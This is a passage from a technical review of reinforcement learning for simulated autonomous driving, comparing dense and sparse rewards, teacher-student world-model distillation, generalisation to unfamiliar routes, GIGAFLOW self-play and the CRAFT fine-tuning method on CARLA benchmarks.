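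On the training routes, the student had 6.1 collisions per kilometre, compared with the teacher's 2.9, and a slightly lower success rate. The rewards may explain the difference in collisions. The teacher lost 500 points for a collision, while the student lost only the chance to earn 1 point on that attempt, just as it would by running out of time. These results conflict with Khanzada and Kwon's conclusion that their students consistently outperform dense-reward teachers.

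### Why adding hindsight replay made the student fail

Hindsight replay and distillation each made lane following learnable from a sparse reward, but the version with both never succeeded on the training routes of either task. Khanzada and Kwon suspect that the relabelled goals interfere with the distilled latent states, but did not investigate further.

The teacher's fixed goal could explain this. With hindsight replay, the same drive earns different rewards depending on the current goal, so the latent state has to include that goal. The teacher always drove for its original reward, so its latent states did not need to encode a changing goal. A student trained to match them might lose the goal information that hindsight replay needs.

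The experiments also limited hindsight replay to new goals at most five steps, or half a second, ahead. At 20 km/h, the car covers 2.8 metres in that time, and it counts as having reached a goal once it is within 2 metres. Most relabelled drives would therefore teach the policy little more than to move forward. Goals further ahead might have made hindsight replay a stronger competitor to the student, especially in overtaking.

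### Was the teacher's reward at fault?

Khanzada and Kwon attribute the teacher's weaker driving to a mismatch between its reward and the success metric. The student was trained on almost exactly the condition that defines success, which gave it a built-in advantage. Training on that condition is a legitimate way to close the gap, but the student's better result doesn't show that the dense reward favoured bad driving.

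The lane-following results on training routes suggest that the dense reward ranked the teacher and student correctly. The student reached the goal more often than the teacher, had fewer collisions and stayed slightly closer to the lane centre, 7.1 cm away on average compared with 7.9 cm. It crossed lane markings slightly more often, 28 times per kilometre compared with 26. The dense reward adds points for reaching the goal and deducts them for collisions, distance from the lane centre and crossing lane markings, so the student would probably have scored higher on it than the teacher. Vasan and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their robot-arm tasks. Khanzada and Kwon did not report returns, and differences in speed or heading could change the comparison. If the student did score higher, the teacher fell short because training had not found the best policy under the dense reward.

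The student also completed 22 percentage points more overtakes than the teacher on the training routes, worth about 44 points per episode under the dense reward. A collision ended the episode and ruled out success, so the student can have collided in at most 6.9% of episodes, for an average penalty of no more than 34 points per episode. The student therefore again scores higher than the teacher when speed, progress and lane position are left out.

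More training could also explain the student's lead. The student had 100,000 updates of its own and also benefited from the teacher's 100,000. Khanzada and Kwon did not test how much the teacher would improve with another 100,000 updates on the dense reward.

They also leave out two comparisons they say they made. In the introduction, they promise to compare distilling the world model with copying the teacher's policy and with starting the student from the teacher's weights. They later say their results show an advantage over both, and in the conclusion they repeat the claim about copying actions and values. But they report results only for the five versions in the tables above, none of which copies the teacher's policy or starts from its weights.

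The most important comparison would be with a policy that starts from the teacher's weights and continues training with the sparse reward, because this is much simpler than distilling a world model into a new student. The lane-following teacher already reached its goal in 70% of training episodes, so the policy would have received frequent rewards from the start. Distillation is justified only if it works better than this simpler method.

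### What the student may inherit from the teacher

Khanzada and Kwon say that the student inherits a better model of how the world behaves without inheriting the biases of the dense reward. The student's policy trains only on predicted success, so its objective contains no dense terms. But the latent states may still be biased, because the teacher's latent states had to predict the dense reward as well as the image and may therefore emphasise whatever the reward measured, such as distance from the lane centre.

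Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, stopping either the reward and value predictions or the redrawing of images from influencing the latent states. Performance depended mostly on redrawing the images. If the same is true of driving, the dense reward may have had little effect on the teacher's latent states.

That would also weaken the case for using a dense reward to train the world model. The teacher's model may have been useful only because the teacher drove far enough to experience whole routes, whereas a policy that crashes early sees just the first few metres. Training a world model without any driving reward would test this. Khanzada and Kwon (2025) already did so in *InDRiVE*, by rewarding a policy for finding situations in which several predictors disagreed. Recorded drives might also be enough to train one, since *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025)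 describes a successor to DreamerV3 that learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

The student's driving style suggests that it inherited some habits from the teacher. Its reward did not depend on distance from the lane centre, yet it stayed about 7 cm from the centre on the training routes. The version with hindsight replay also had a sparse reward, but it averaged 39 cm from the centre and crossed lane markings 159 times per kilometre. Keeping to the centre may just be the best way to reach the goal, and the student was better at reaching it. But the student's driving closely resembles the teacher's, and inheriting habits could be a problem in a task where the teacher's habits were harmful.

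It is also unclear how the student found its first successes. Matching the teacher's latent states provides no reward, and the student's policy began with random weights. With the sparse reward alone, the same algorithm never learned to succeed on the training routes. Khanzada and Kwon list stored drives by the teacher among the first stage's outputs, but their description of the second stage mentions only drives by the student. If the student also trained on the teacher's drives, it would have had many examples of success from the beginning. It could then have learned the teacher's style from this data, even though no loss term compares their actions.

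Errors can also pass from teacher to student. The teacher's model is likely to be most accurate in situations the teacher often met, such as driving near the lane centre. When the student goes elsewhere, the matching terms still pull its predictions towards the teacher's, even when those are wrong. Khanzada and Kwon say that using the teacher's model in places the teacher would not visit helps the student generalise, but they report no experiment that isolates this effect.

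### Methods that keep the same reward

The matching terms closely resemble those in *TWIST* (Yamada, Rigter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for robots. Its teacher receives exact simulator data, such as object positions, while its student receives only camera images. The simulator randomises the colours and textures in these images so that the student can cope with how the real world looks. The student learns to match the teacher's memory, expectations and interpretations, both on stored data and on imagined sequences. Leaving out the imagined sequences clearly reduced performance.

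Yamada and colleagues then connected the teacher's policy to the student's latent states without further training. In a simulated walking task, this scored 666, compared with 395 for a DreamerV2 policy trained directly on the randomised images and 800 for one with exact data. The method also succeeded much more often than the alternatives at pushing or lifting a block with a real robot arm. Reusing the policy makes sense here because the teacher and the student have the same task and reward. In Khanzada and Kwon's setting, reusing the teacher's policy would have carried over the driving behaviour they wanted to avoid, so they had to train a new one.

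Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to driving in *Raw2Drive*. Their teacher receives top-down maps that CARLA draws from ground truth. They call these maps privileged information, whereas Khanzada and Kwon treat a similar image as an ordinary observation. The student receives images from several cameras and measurements of the car's own motion. During training, the teacher's and student's world models follow the same imagined actions, and the teacher's model supplies the predicted rewards. The student's policy starts from the teacher's policy and also learns to imitate its actions.

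Yang and colleagues used the teacher's reward predictions because the camera-based model had trouble learning to predict rewards itself. Two nearly identical images can have very different rewards, such as those just before and just after a collision. On ten test routes, training a reward predictor on the camera images lowered the driving score from 83.5 to 46.6. Khanzada and Kwon's student has to learn an even more abrupt reward, which is zero at every step except the last one of a successful drive, though the student's simpler image may make this easier.

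*Raw2Drive* also includes an experiment close to the one missing from Khanzada and Kwon's results. The teacher's policy had a driving score of 58.4 on the ten routes when used unchanged, and 83.5 after further training in the student's world model. The finished policy had a success rate of 50% on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, against 35% for the best imitation method in the comparison.

| Method | Teacher's input | Student's input | Reward | Student's policy |
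|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST | Exact simulator data | Camera images | Same for both | The teacher's, unchanged |
| Raw2Drive | Top-down maps from ground truth | Cameras and motion sensors | Same for both | Starts as the teacher's and trains further |
| Khanzada and Kwon | Top-down image | The same image | Dense for the teacher, sparse for the student | Starts from random weights |

TWIST and Raw2Drive remove the need for privileged inputs, but any flaw in the reward still affects the final policy. Khanzada and Kwon's method instead changes the reward and leaves the inputs unchanged.

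In *Think2Drive*, Li, Jia and colleagues trained a single DreamerV3-style planner on exact simulator data, with a dense reward throughout. It has no student, although it can serve as a teacher for other systems, and it scored 85% on Bench2Drive with its privileged inputs. Partway through training, they reset all the planner's weights to random values but kept the world model. The new planner could learn quickly because the world model already predicted dense rewards well. Without this reset, the planner tended to get stuck in policies that worked only in easy situations, such as always keeping a long distance from the car ahead, and its success rate was much lower.

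A new policy trained with an experienced world model can therefore do better than an old policy, even when the reward stays the same. Khanzada and Kwon's student was also a new policy trained with an experienced model, so some of its advantage may have come from the fresh start. They could test this by training another student with the same distillation but the teacher's dense reward. If that student also reached the goal in over 90% of training episodes, the switch to a sparse reward would not be the reason for the improvement.

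## Unfamiliar roads as a rival explanation

Khanzada and Kwon attribute their teacher's weak results on new routes largely to its dense reward. But their student, which had a sparse reward, also had a much lower success rate on new routes than on its training routes. Too little variety in training may explain many of these failures.

### The fall in success under each reward

The table compares success on training routes and on new routes for every version that learned its task:

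| Task and policy | Training routes | New routes | Fall in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, dense teacher | 69.5% | 40.3% | 29 | 58% |
| Lane following, sparse with hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 21 | 69% |
| Lane following, sparse student | 92.5% | 49.5% | 43 | 54% |
| Overtaking, dense teacher | 95.3% | 0.2% | 95 | 0.2% |
| Overtaking, sparse student | 93.2% | 6.2% | 87 | 7% |

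Success still fell on unfamiliar roads after the reward was changed. In lane following, the student lost more points than the teacher and kept a slightly smaller share of its success. A policy that never succeeds on any road would show no drop, so a small drop alone doesn't mean that a policy is good.

The teacher failed on 60% of new lane-following drives, and the student, which was trained on success, failed on 50%. In overtaking, the failure rates were 99.8% and 94%. If the dense reward were the main cause of the teacher's failures, the student should have avoided most of them. Some of the student's faults may have come from the teacher's world model, but the version with hindsight replay had no teacher and still failed on 54% of new lane-following drives.

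The teacher also drove badly on new routes by the standards of its own reward. In lane following, its average distance from the lane centre rose from 8 cm to 82 cm, its lane crossings rose from 26 to 69 per kilometre, and it collided far more often. The dense reward penalises all three. This suggests that the teacher was not exploiting a faulty reward, because a policy that did so would keep earning the reward while failing the task.

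The new routes may also be harder. All the lane-following training roads are pieces of one long route, while the test includes straight, single-turn and multi-turn routes. Training a policy on the test routes would show what success rate is achievable on them. The policies also lack route information, so their input doesn't indicate which way to go at a new junction, and neither a better reward nor more training roads would fix this.

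### Better transfer with an unchanged reward

In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) varied what the world model learned but gave every policy the same dense reward, which was much like the earlier lane-following teacher's. The policies trained in CARLA's Town05 and Town06, then drove in Town03 and Town04 without further training. Each town had six fixed routes, clear weather and no traffic. The policies used front-camera images and trained for 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of driving.

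The full method gives the world model two extra tasks during training:

1. **Predicting what future images show.** OpenCLIP, an existing network that learned from images paired with text, turns each camera image into 512 numbers that describe its content. The world model has to predict these numbers for each of the next five steps, which cover a quarter of a second.
2. **Hiding the town.** A classifier tries to tell which training town an image came from, using a set of features computed from the world model's memory. Training improves the classifier while pushing the features the other way, so that they reveal less about the town.

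The policy itself drives from the world model's ordinary latent state and needs neither task after training. The table shows average success over five random seeds, with 60 drives per town for each seed:

| Version | Town03 | Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DreamerV3-style policy | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| Plain policy, camera images randomly distorted in training | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| Plain policy, town hidden in the ordinary latent state | 28.3% | 82.5% |
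| Extra networks without either task | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| Predicting image content only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
| Hiding the town in the extra features only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both tasks | 36.6% | 85.6% |

The reward was the same for every version, so it cannot explain the differences in this table. Random changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise raised success in Town04 from 33% to 80% without adding any new roads.

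Khanzada and Kwon conclude that the two extra tasks work best together. Predicting image content alone did about as well as adding the extra networks without giving them a task. With only the town-hiding task, cars crept along at about 1 km/h. Adding a town-classification task to the two reduced success to 8.2% in Town03 and 56.9% in Town04.

Each town has six routes, so one route can change a success rate by up to 17 percentage points. In Town03, the policy trained on distorted images completed one route on 98% of attempts and another on 74%, but never completed the other four. The full method's published 95% confidence interval in Town03, 30.5% to 42.7%, accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of routes.

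Khanzada and Kwon report the policies' success rates only for the new towns, so we also can't tell how much those rates fell when the towns changed. The plain policy may have driven poorly in its training towns too. If so, some of the improvement came from better learning in general.

None of these figures can be compared with those of the 2025 study. The full method's 85.6% in Town04 is for following a route on empty roads, with a front camera and working brakes, while the earlier student's 6.2% there is for overtaking another car, with a top-down image and no brakes.

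The Town04 results still hint at a mismatch between the reward and success. The policy trained on distorted images stayed closer to the path than the full method, had smaller heading errors and averaged a speed closer to the reward's target of 5 m/s, but it completed fewer routes.

### Shortcuts in a planner that had no reward

Imitation offers a cleaner test, because a planner that copies recorded drives has no reward to exploit. *PlanT 2.0* copies PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA driver, and receives exact object positions. The test used 20 routes in CARLA's Town13, averaging 12.4 km, and a normalised driving score that corrects for how penalties multiply on long routes. The planner scored 28.6 when its training data included Town13 and 13.4 when it did not, while route completion fell only from 91% to 83%.

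Familiarity with the town is one possible cause. Another is the variety of the data, since Town13 supplied almost 40% of the original set and the developers replaced that share with repeated drives from other towns.

They then altered individual scenes to find out what the planner was reacting to:

- They moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and the planner still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it planned a path straight into the sign.
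- They placed the car closer to an obstacle than in the training data. The planner did not steer more sharply, and its path led to a collision.
- They turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to pass an obstacle. The planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite oncoming traffic, because PDM-Lite starts this manoeuvre only when the road is clear.

Each of these shortcuts works in the training data and fails elsewhere. In a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they could easily look like the effects of a bad reward.

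The comparison is limited because the planner learned only from successful drives by a driver that followed nearly the same path each time. The planner often accelerated after a crash because its data contained no crashes. A reinforcement learning policy trains on its own mistakes, so it may be less prone to some of these shortcuts. *PlanT 2.0* shows that uniform training data can cause such failures, but it does not show how often this happens in policies trained on rewards.

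### More scenes with the same reward

Researchers can test the effect of variety directly by keeping the reward fixed and changing the number of training scenes. Simulators that assemble roads automatically make this practical. *MetaDrive* (2021) introduced a simulator that can create unlimited scenes from generated roads and recorded traffic, and included a benchmark of how well policies drive in scenes outside their training set.

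Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes in their 2026 self-play study and kept its sparse reward the same. They trained policies on between 10 and 50,000 scenes from recorded traffic, each lasting 9 seconds. For a hard test, they took 10,000 unseen scenes and chose the 200 in which the recorded car's path crossed other road users' paths most often. The policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements:

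| Training scenes | Reached the goal without a fault | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 46% |
| 100 | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 4% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 5% |

Success on new scenes nearly tripled with no change to the reward, and most of the gain came from the first 1,000 training scenes. A policy trained on 10 scenes could therefore look badly misaligned with its deployment metric when its main problem was too little training on different roads. Khanzada and Kwon's lane-following policies, which were trained on pieces of a single route, may have had a similar problem.

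More scenes did not correct everything. The cars still drove much faster than people do, because discounting favours haste on every road.

### GIGAFLOW's randomised reward

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, which combines varied training with a many-term reward, a type often blamed for poor transfer. One policy drives all the cars in simulated traffic, and each car has its own random reward weights. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, the reward has nine individually tuned terms.

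Sisask and colleagues built a similar system and published their values, which may differ from the originals. *C* is a random weight, drawn separately for each term, and *v* is speed in metres per second:

| Event or behaviour | Points | Range of *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | Fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −*C* × (1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −*C* × (1 + 0.1*v*) | 0 to 1 |
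| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −*C* | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −*C* per step | 0 to 0.01 |

Three smaller terms favour driving near the lane centre, pointing along the lane and moving forward.

A collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2*C* points from a car's reward, where *C* is the car's collision weight. With *C* = 1, the penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints. With *C* = 0.1, it is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint, so a car can increase its total reward by taking a reckless shortcut. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set the penalty weights to their maximum, which makes the policy drive as cautiously as it has learned to.

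After its trillion training steps, GIGAFLOW's cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents of hitting something or leaving the road in a long self-play test. The policy also did well on benchmarks for which it had no specific training. The table compares its scores with those of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained. One is a Transformer, which relates all the objects in a scene to one another, and the other is Deep Sets, a simpler design. The first three rows are CARLA driving scores. Waymax replays scenes from real roads, and its score is a combined measure devised for GIGAFLOW:

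| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Transformer | Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 96.4 | 93.6 |

Researchers call such results "zero-shot", but GIGAFLOW trained on CARLA's maps, so the roads in the CARLA test were familiar even if the routes were not. The Waymax result is better evidence that GIGAFLOW can drive on new roads.

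### Variety, scale or reward conditioning?

Giving the policy its reward weights does not guarantee good transfer, because Sisask and colleagues also did this and scored far lower in CARLA. The method also mixes the two causes at issue, because random weights change the reward and add variety by filling the training traffic with cautious and reckless drivers.

Scale is not a sufficient explanation either. The Deep Sets network trained on 630 years of driving (about 200 billion steps) and the Transformer on only 57, but the Transformer completed more of its routes in all three CARLA tests and scored higher on Waymax. The networks differ in design, so the comparison does not show that extra experience is useless. GIGAFLOW also used a network about ten times as large as either.

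Variety in the vehicles mattered. Sisask and colleagues randomly changed each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10%. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the cars handle differently from those in the training simulator.

Variety in the roads is harder to judge. Their training map covers 436 km of lanes in the Estonian city of Tartu, and they suspect that some cars stopped in tight CARLA turns because the map had nothing similar. But unfinished routes explain only a small part of the difference in driving score between the Transformer and GIGAFLOW. On the Leaderboard 1.0 routes, the Transformer had a route completion of 84% and an infraction score of 0.41, compared with 97% and 0.95 for GIGAFLOW. Raising only the Transformer's route completion to GIGAFLOW's level would give a driving score of roughly 97 × 0.41 = 40,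 while raising only its infraction score would give about 84 × 0.95 = 80.

Many of these infractions trace back to the training rules. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer:

- In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward did not penalise this, but CARLA does if the car is not yet fully inside the junction.
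- In the other 16%, the car went around the stop line by driving in the oncoming lane, which avoided the training penalty.

Stop signs were another common source of infractions, and the training reward had no term for stopping at them. This was a mismatch between reward and metric, and more varied roads would probably not have removed it. It is unclear why GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, since Sisask and colleagues believe that it modelled them in much the same way as stop signs.

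Training on varied scenes has also worked with a dense reward on motorways. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-term reward that includes progress, speed and lane alignment. The training scenes varied randomly in the number of cars and lorries, their sizes, their starting speeds and their lane changes, and each vehicle had a target speed as an input. In 512 unseen scenes from real motorways, the policy reached its goals without a collision in 96.3% of cases. A policy trained with a dense reward can therefore transfer well, at least on short drives with accurate information about the surrounding traffic.

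### Crossing the reward with the number of routes

An experiment could separate the two causes by training policies with each reward on different numbers of routes. Let *S*(*r*, *n*) be the success rate on new routes after training with reward *r* on *n* routes. The effect of the reward at a given number of routes is

$$S(\text{sparse}, n) - S(\text{dense}, n)$$

and the effect of going from *n* routes to a larger number *N* under one reward is

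$$S(r, N) - S(r, n)$$

A suitable design might use 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 routes, with the same learning algorithm, number of steps and set of random seeds for every combination. The possible outcomes have different meanings:

- If both rewards give low success with few routes and similarly high success with many, lack of variety was the main cause.
- If the dense policy stays behind however many routes it has, the reward or the training process is at fault, and the dense return would help to tell which.
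- If the dense policy is behind only when there are few routes, the two causes interact. The dense reward then encourages habits that varied roads would correct.

The same program should generate the training and test routes, so that they are equally difficult, and the policy should receive its assigned route as input. The researchers would also have to report success on the training routes, because with a fixed number of training steps, the policy practices each route less as the number of routes grows. Policies trained with sparse rewards would need a way to reach their first successes, such as goals that start close and move farther away. Policies trained with dense rewards should then have the same sequence of goals, or the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the curriculum.

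Khanzada and Kwon changed the reward but kept one set of training routes for each task. Cornelisse and colleagues came closer to the full design by repeating their scene-count experiment with an added term that keeps the policy close to the behavior in 30 minutes of recorded human driving. With 10 training scenes, the term raised success on the hard test from 31% to 43%, but with 50,000 scenes the increase was only from 91% to 93%. This resembles the third outcome, in which the training objective matters most when scenes are scarce. The result is only partial evidence about dense rewards, because both versions used the same sparse reward and the added term introduced new information from human drivers.

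## Correcting dense scores with events from full simulation

A dense score can reward the right things and still mislead a policy if it relies on a wrong forecast of other traffic. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in policies that have already learned to drive by imitation. It scores many possible paths for the car using a forecast that takes little compute, then corrects those scores using collisions and violations that occur when the car drives in CARLA. On a modified version of Bench2Drive, the method raised driving scores by 2 to 5 points.

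### Scoring every path in a forecast

At each decision, the policy gives every option on a list a probability and picks one. A controller then turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking. Fine-tuning changes only these probabilities and leaves the networks that process the camera images as they were. The dense score works like this:

1. The car drives in CARLA. At each decision, the program stores the candidate paths, the map, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users.
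2. A simple forecast simulates the next 2 seconds for every candidate. The car follows the path, while each other vehicle briefly continues what it was doing, then eases off the throttle and brakes.
3. Each candidate earns up to 8 points per step for progress, and fewer if it strays from the route, the lane centre or the right heading. It loses 40 to 60 points for a collision, depending on speed, and 40 for running a red light or a stop sign.
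4. The program compares each candidate's total, *R*, with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the whole group:

$$\Phi = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive Φ makes a path more likely, and a negative one less likely. Chen and colleagues keep σ at 5 or above so that trivial differences between paths don't produce large scores.

This group-relative scoring comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which was introduced in 2024 with the language model DeepSeekMath. It needs no critic because it compares each candidate with the others in its group. Several research teams have used it to tune driving policies on NAVSIM's PDM score. However, *ReactBench-AD* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing from a group whose candidates all receive the same reward. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring the policy's whole list of options instead of a random sample.

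### Penalties from the drive itself

CARLA simulates only the path the car takes, but it also simulates how the traffic responds. The corrective reward deducts 5 points for a collision, 2 for running a red light or a stop sign, and smaller amounts for leaving the road or the route. It also penalises a car that hardly moves when it has a green light and a clear path, which should discourage the waiting Jaeger and colleagues saw under the Roach reward.

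The penalty for a fault also counts against earlier decisions, with a discount factor of 0.8. The program divides the total by 8 and limits it to between −1 and 1. A decision that leads immediately to a collision therefore gets −5/8, or −0.625. A faultless drive gets 0, because the corrective reward contains only penalties.

Another term keeps the policy close to a slowly updated average of its earlier versions, so that it doesn't lose what it learned from imitation.

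### Splitting the policy gradient

The case for combining the two signals rests on a simple identity. The advantage *A*(*s*, τ) is the extra return the car can expect in situation *s* if it takes path τ instead of choosing as it usually does. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's weights, θ, to increase its expected return, *J*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)\, A(s,\tau)\right]$$

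Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a path, and 𝔼 is an average over the situations the policy meets and the paths it picks. The formula makes paths more likely in proportion to their advantage.

With Φ for the dense score and Δ = *A* − Φ for its error, or residual, the gradient splits into a proxy term and a residual term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)\, \Phi\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid s)\, \Delta\right]$$

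This identity holds because Φ and Δ add up to *A*, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Both averages must cover the same situations and paths, which is why Chen and colleagues score candidates in situations that the current policy has reached. The identity would also hold if Φ were random numbers, so it is not evidence that the forecast is good.

What a good forecast offers is less noise. The program can compute the proxy term from all the candidates without driving any of them, so only the residual has to come from a limited number of drives. In a given situation, the variance of the residual across paths is

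$$\mathrm{Var}(A - \Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, \Phi)$$

This is smaller than the variance of *A* whenever the covariance of *A* and Φ is more than half the variance of Φ. The dense score can therefore be wrong in detail, but it has to rank the paths roughly as the true advantage does. *Q-Prop* (2016) applied the idea before it was used in driving, with a learned critic as the proxy.

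### An example with three paths

Suppose a car is waiting to join a road as another car approaches. It can pull out, edge forward or wait, and the policy currently picks each with equal probability. The forecast, in which the other car brakes, gives the three paths 60, 40 and 20 points. The table shows the resulting dense scores and two invented sets of true advantages, one for a driver who does brake and one for a driver who doesn't:

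| | Pull out | Edge forward | Wait | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense score | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.00 |
| True advantage, other driver brakes | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1.17 |
| Residual | −0.22 | 0.50 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| True advantage, other driver does not brake | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| Residual | −3.22 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 5.21 |

If the other driver brakes, the covariance is 1.02, above the threshold of 0.5, and the residual varies much less than the true advantage. If the driver doesn't brake, the covariance is −1.02 and the residual varies more than twice as much as the true advantage. Adding the exact residual would restore the true advantage in both cases, but the residual would be hardest to estimate where the forecast is most misleading.

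Chen and colleagues use a much smaller correction than the exact residual. If the car pulls out and crashes at once, the correction is −0.625, with a weight of 0.5. The combined score for pulling out is then 1.22 − 0.31 = 0.91. This is still the highest of the three, so the correction weakens the wrong preference but does not reverse it. Even the largest correction they allow would leave the score at 0.72. The correction can change the ranking only when the dense scores are closer together. These figures follow from the published weights and leave out the term that keeps the policy near its earlier versions.

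### An approximate correction

The exact residual is the true advantage minus the dense score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction approximates only the part of this residual that involves critical events. It doesn't estimate the full advantage either. When a crash happens that the forecast already predicted, the correction penalizes the policy a second time. If the forecast wrongly predicted a crash and the car then drives the path safely, the path gets no credit. Chen and colleagues also prove that the error in the gradient stays small if the error in the estimated residual is small, but they don't measure the error in the residual.

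Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, keep the correction exact on average. They pair each run in a high-fidelity simulator with a low-fidelity run that has the same starting state and the same random choices by the policy. They subtract the low-fidelity result, suitably scaled, and add back its average over many low-fidelity runs. The low-fidelity simulator's errors cancel on average, so it affects the noise in the gradient estimate but adds no bias. The method stayed effective in a robotics task even when the low-fidelity simulator's reward was the negative of the true one. It still needs full returns from the high-fidelity simulator, which Chen and colleagues avoid relying on because serious events are rare and make the returns very noisy.

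### Results on Bench2Drive

Chen and colleagues tuned three camera-based policies. HiP-AD chooses among 48 combinations of path and speed, MindDrive uses a vision-language model to choose a speed, and their version of SparseDriveV2 chooses from 512 preset paths. They compared their method with GRPO, which had only the dense forecast scores, and with PPO and REINFORCE++, which applied the same kind of dense reward to the drives in CARLA. Each cell shows the driving score and the success rate:

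| Training | HiP-AD | MindDrive | SparseDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.5 / 53.6% | 62.6 / 40.5% | 66.4 / 45.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 74.8 / 55.0% | 63.7 / 41.4% | 66.6 / 46.4% |
| PPO | 73.6 / 53.2% | 64.6 / 42.7% | 67.4 / 49.1% |
| GRPO | 75.3 / 55.9% | 65.1 / 43.2% | 68.4 / 48.2% |
| CRAFT | 75.8 / 56.4% | 67.5 / 46.4% | 71.1 / 50.5% |

CRAFT came first in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. Its lead over GRPO in HiP-AD's success rate is one route out of 220. Each result comes from one seed. Chen and colleagues justify this by showing that five other policies each scored similarly when tested repeatedly, but those tests don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

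The starting scores are also surprisingly low. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives official driving scores of 89.2 for its full system and 86.8 for HiP-AD, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists 78.0 for MindDrive. All three policies scored below these figures even after tuning with CRAFT. Chen and colleagues changed the test so that a collision ends the route, shortened the time limits and repaired several faulty scenarios. These changes shifted the scores of the five other policies by +2 to −8 points, but the three tuned policies started 13 to 23 points below their official scores. The smaller list of paths may explain some of SparseDriveV2's gap. The comparison between training methods is still fair, but some of the gains may be easier to achieve from a weak starting point.

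For SparseDriveV2, the group added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.4 | 77.5% | 0.80 | 45.5% |
| Staying close to earlier versions | 66.5 | 76.7% | 0.81 | 46.4% |
| Dense forecast scores added | 68.4 | 78.3% | 0.82 | 48.2% |
| Correction added | 71.1 | 80.0% | 0.84 | 50.5% |

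The correction added 2.7 points to the driving score, more than the dense scores did. Route completion rose too, so the policy didn't avoid infractions simply by stopping. But the table doesn't include a version with the correction and no dense scores, so we can't tell whether the policy needs both signals or whether the penalties from CARLA alone would have produced most of the improvement.

### More data and longer routes

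When Chen and colleagues trained on more data, only CRAFT improved consistently. GRPO gained little and then got worse at larger scales. They suggest that errors in the forecast had become the main obstacle. This is plausible, because a policy that trains longer on a biased score has more opportunity to learn the score's errors. To confirm it, they would need to show that the dense score kept rising while the driving got worse. Otherwise, unstable training could explain the decline.

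PPO and REINFORCE++ also gained less as the data grew, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how rarely informative events occur in CARLA. But their training runs lasted only 6 to 10 hours on eight GPUs. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) tuned a camera-based policy with PPO for about six days, using 64 copies of CARLA and a reward based on CaRL's. The policy's driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18 to 40, and its success rate rose from 0% to 25%. Full simulation can therefore provide enough feedback on its own if researchers can run enough of it.

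CRAFT's gains carried over only weakly to Longest6 v2. Tuning SparseDriveV2 on Bench2Drive raised its driving score on Longest6 v2 by 2.2 points but did not raise its success rate. Longest6 v2 routes are about ten times as long as Bench2Drive's, so a car has many more chances to commit an infraction, and one is enough to rule out success. Shi and colleagues tested six earlier camera-based policies on Longest6 v2, and none completed a route successfully. A policy could therefore improve a good deal while its success rate stays at zero. Chen and colleagues report only the changes in the scores, so it is unclear whether this happened with SparseDriveV2.

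### Errors in the forecast

The mismatch here comes mainly from the traffic forecast. Both of Chen and colleagues' rewards draw on the progress and infraction terms of CaRL's reward, and both penalise collisions, traffic violations and leaving the road. They can still score the same path differently, because one depends on predicted traffic and the other on what happens in CARLA. In the forecast, other vehicles brake whatever the self-driving car does, which can make a reckless merge seem safe and following a steadily moving vehicle seem dangerous.

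The dense reward also fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car check. A car that makes full progress for one second and then crashes earns about 73 points and loses about 49 after discounting, so it scores higher than a car that stands still, which earns 0. Even a perfect forecast would not change this ranking.

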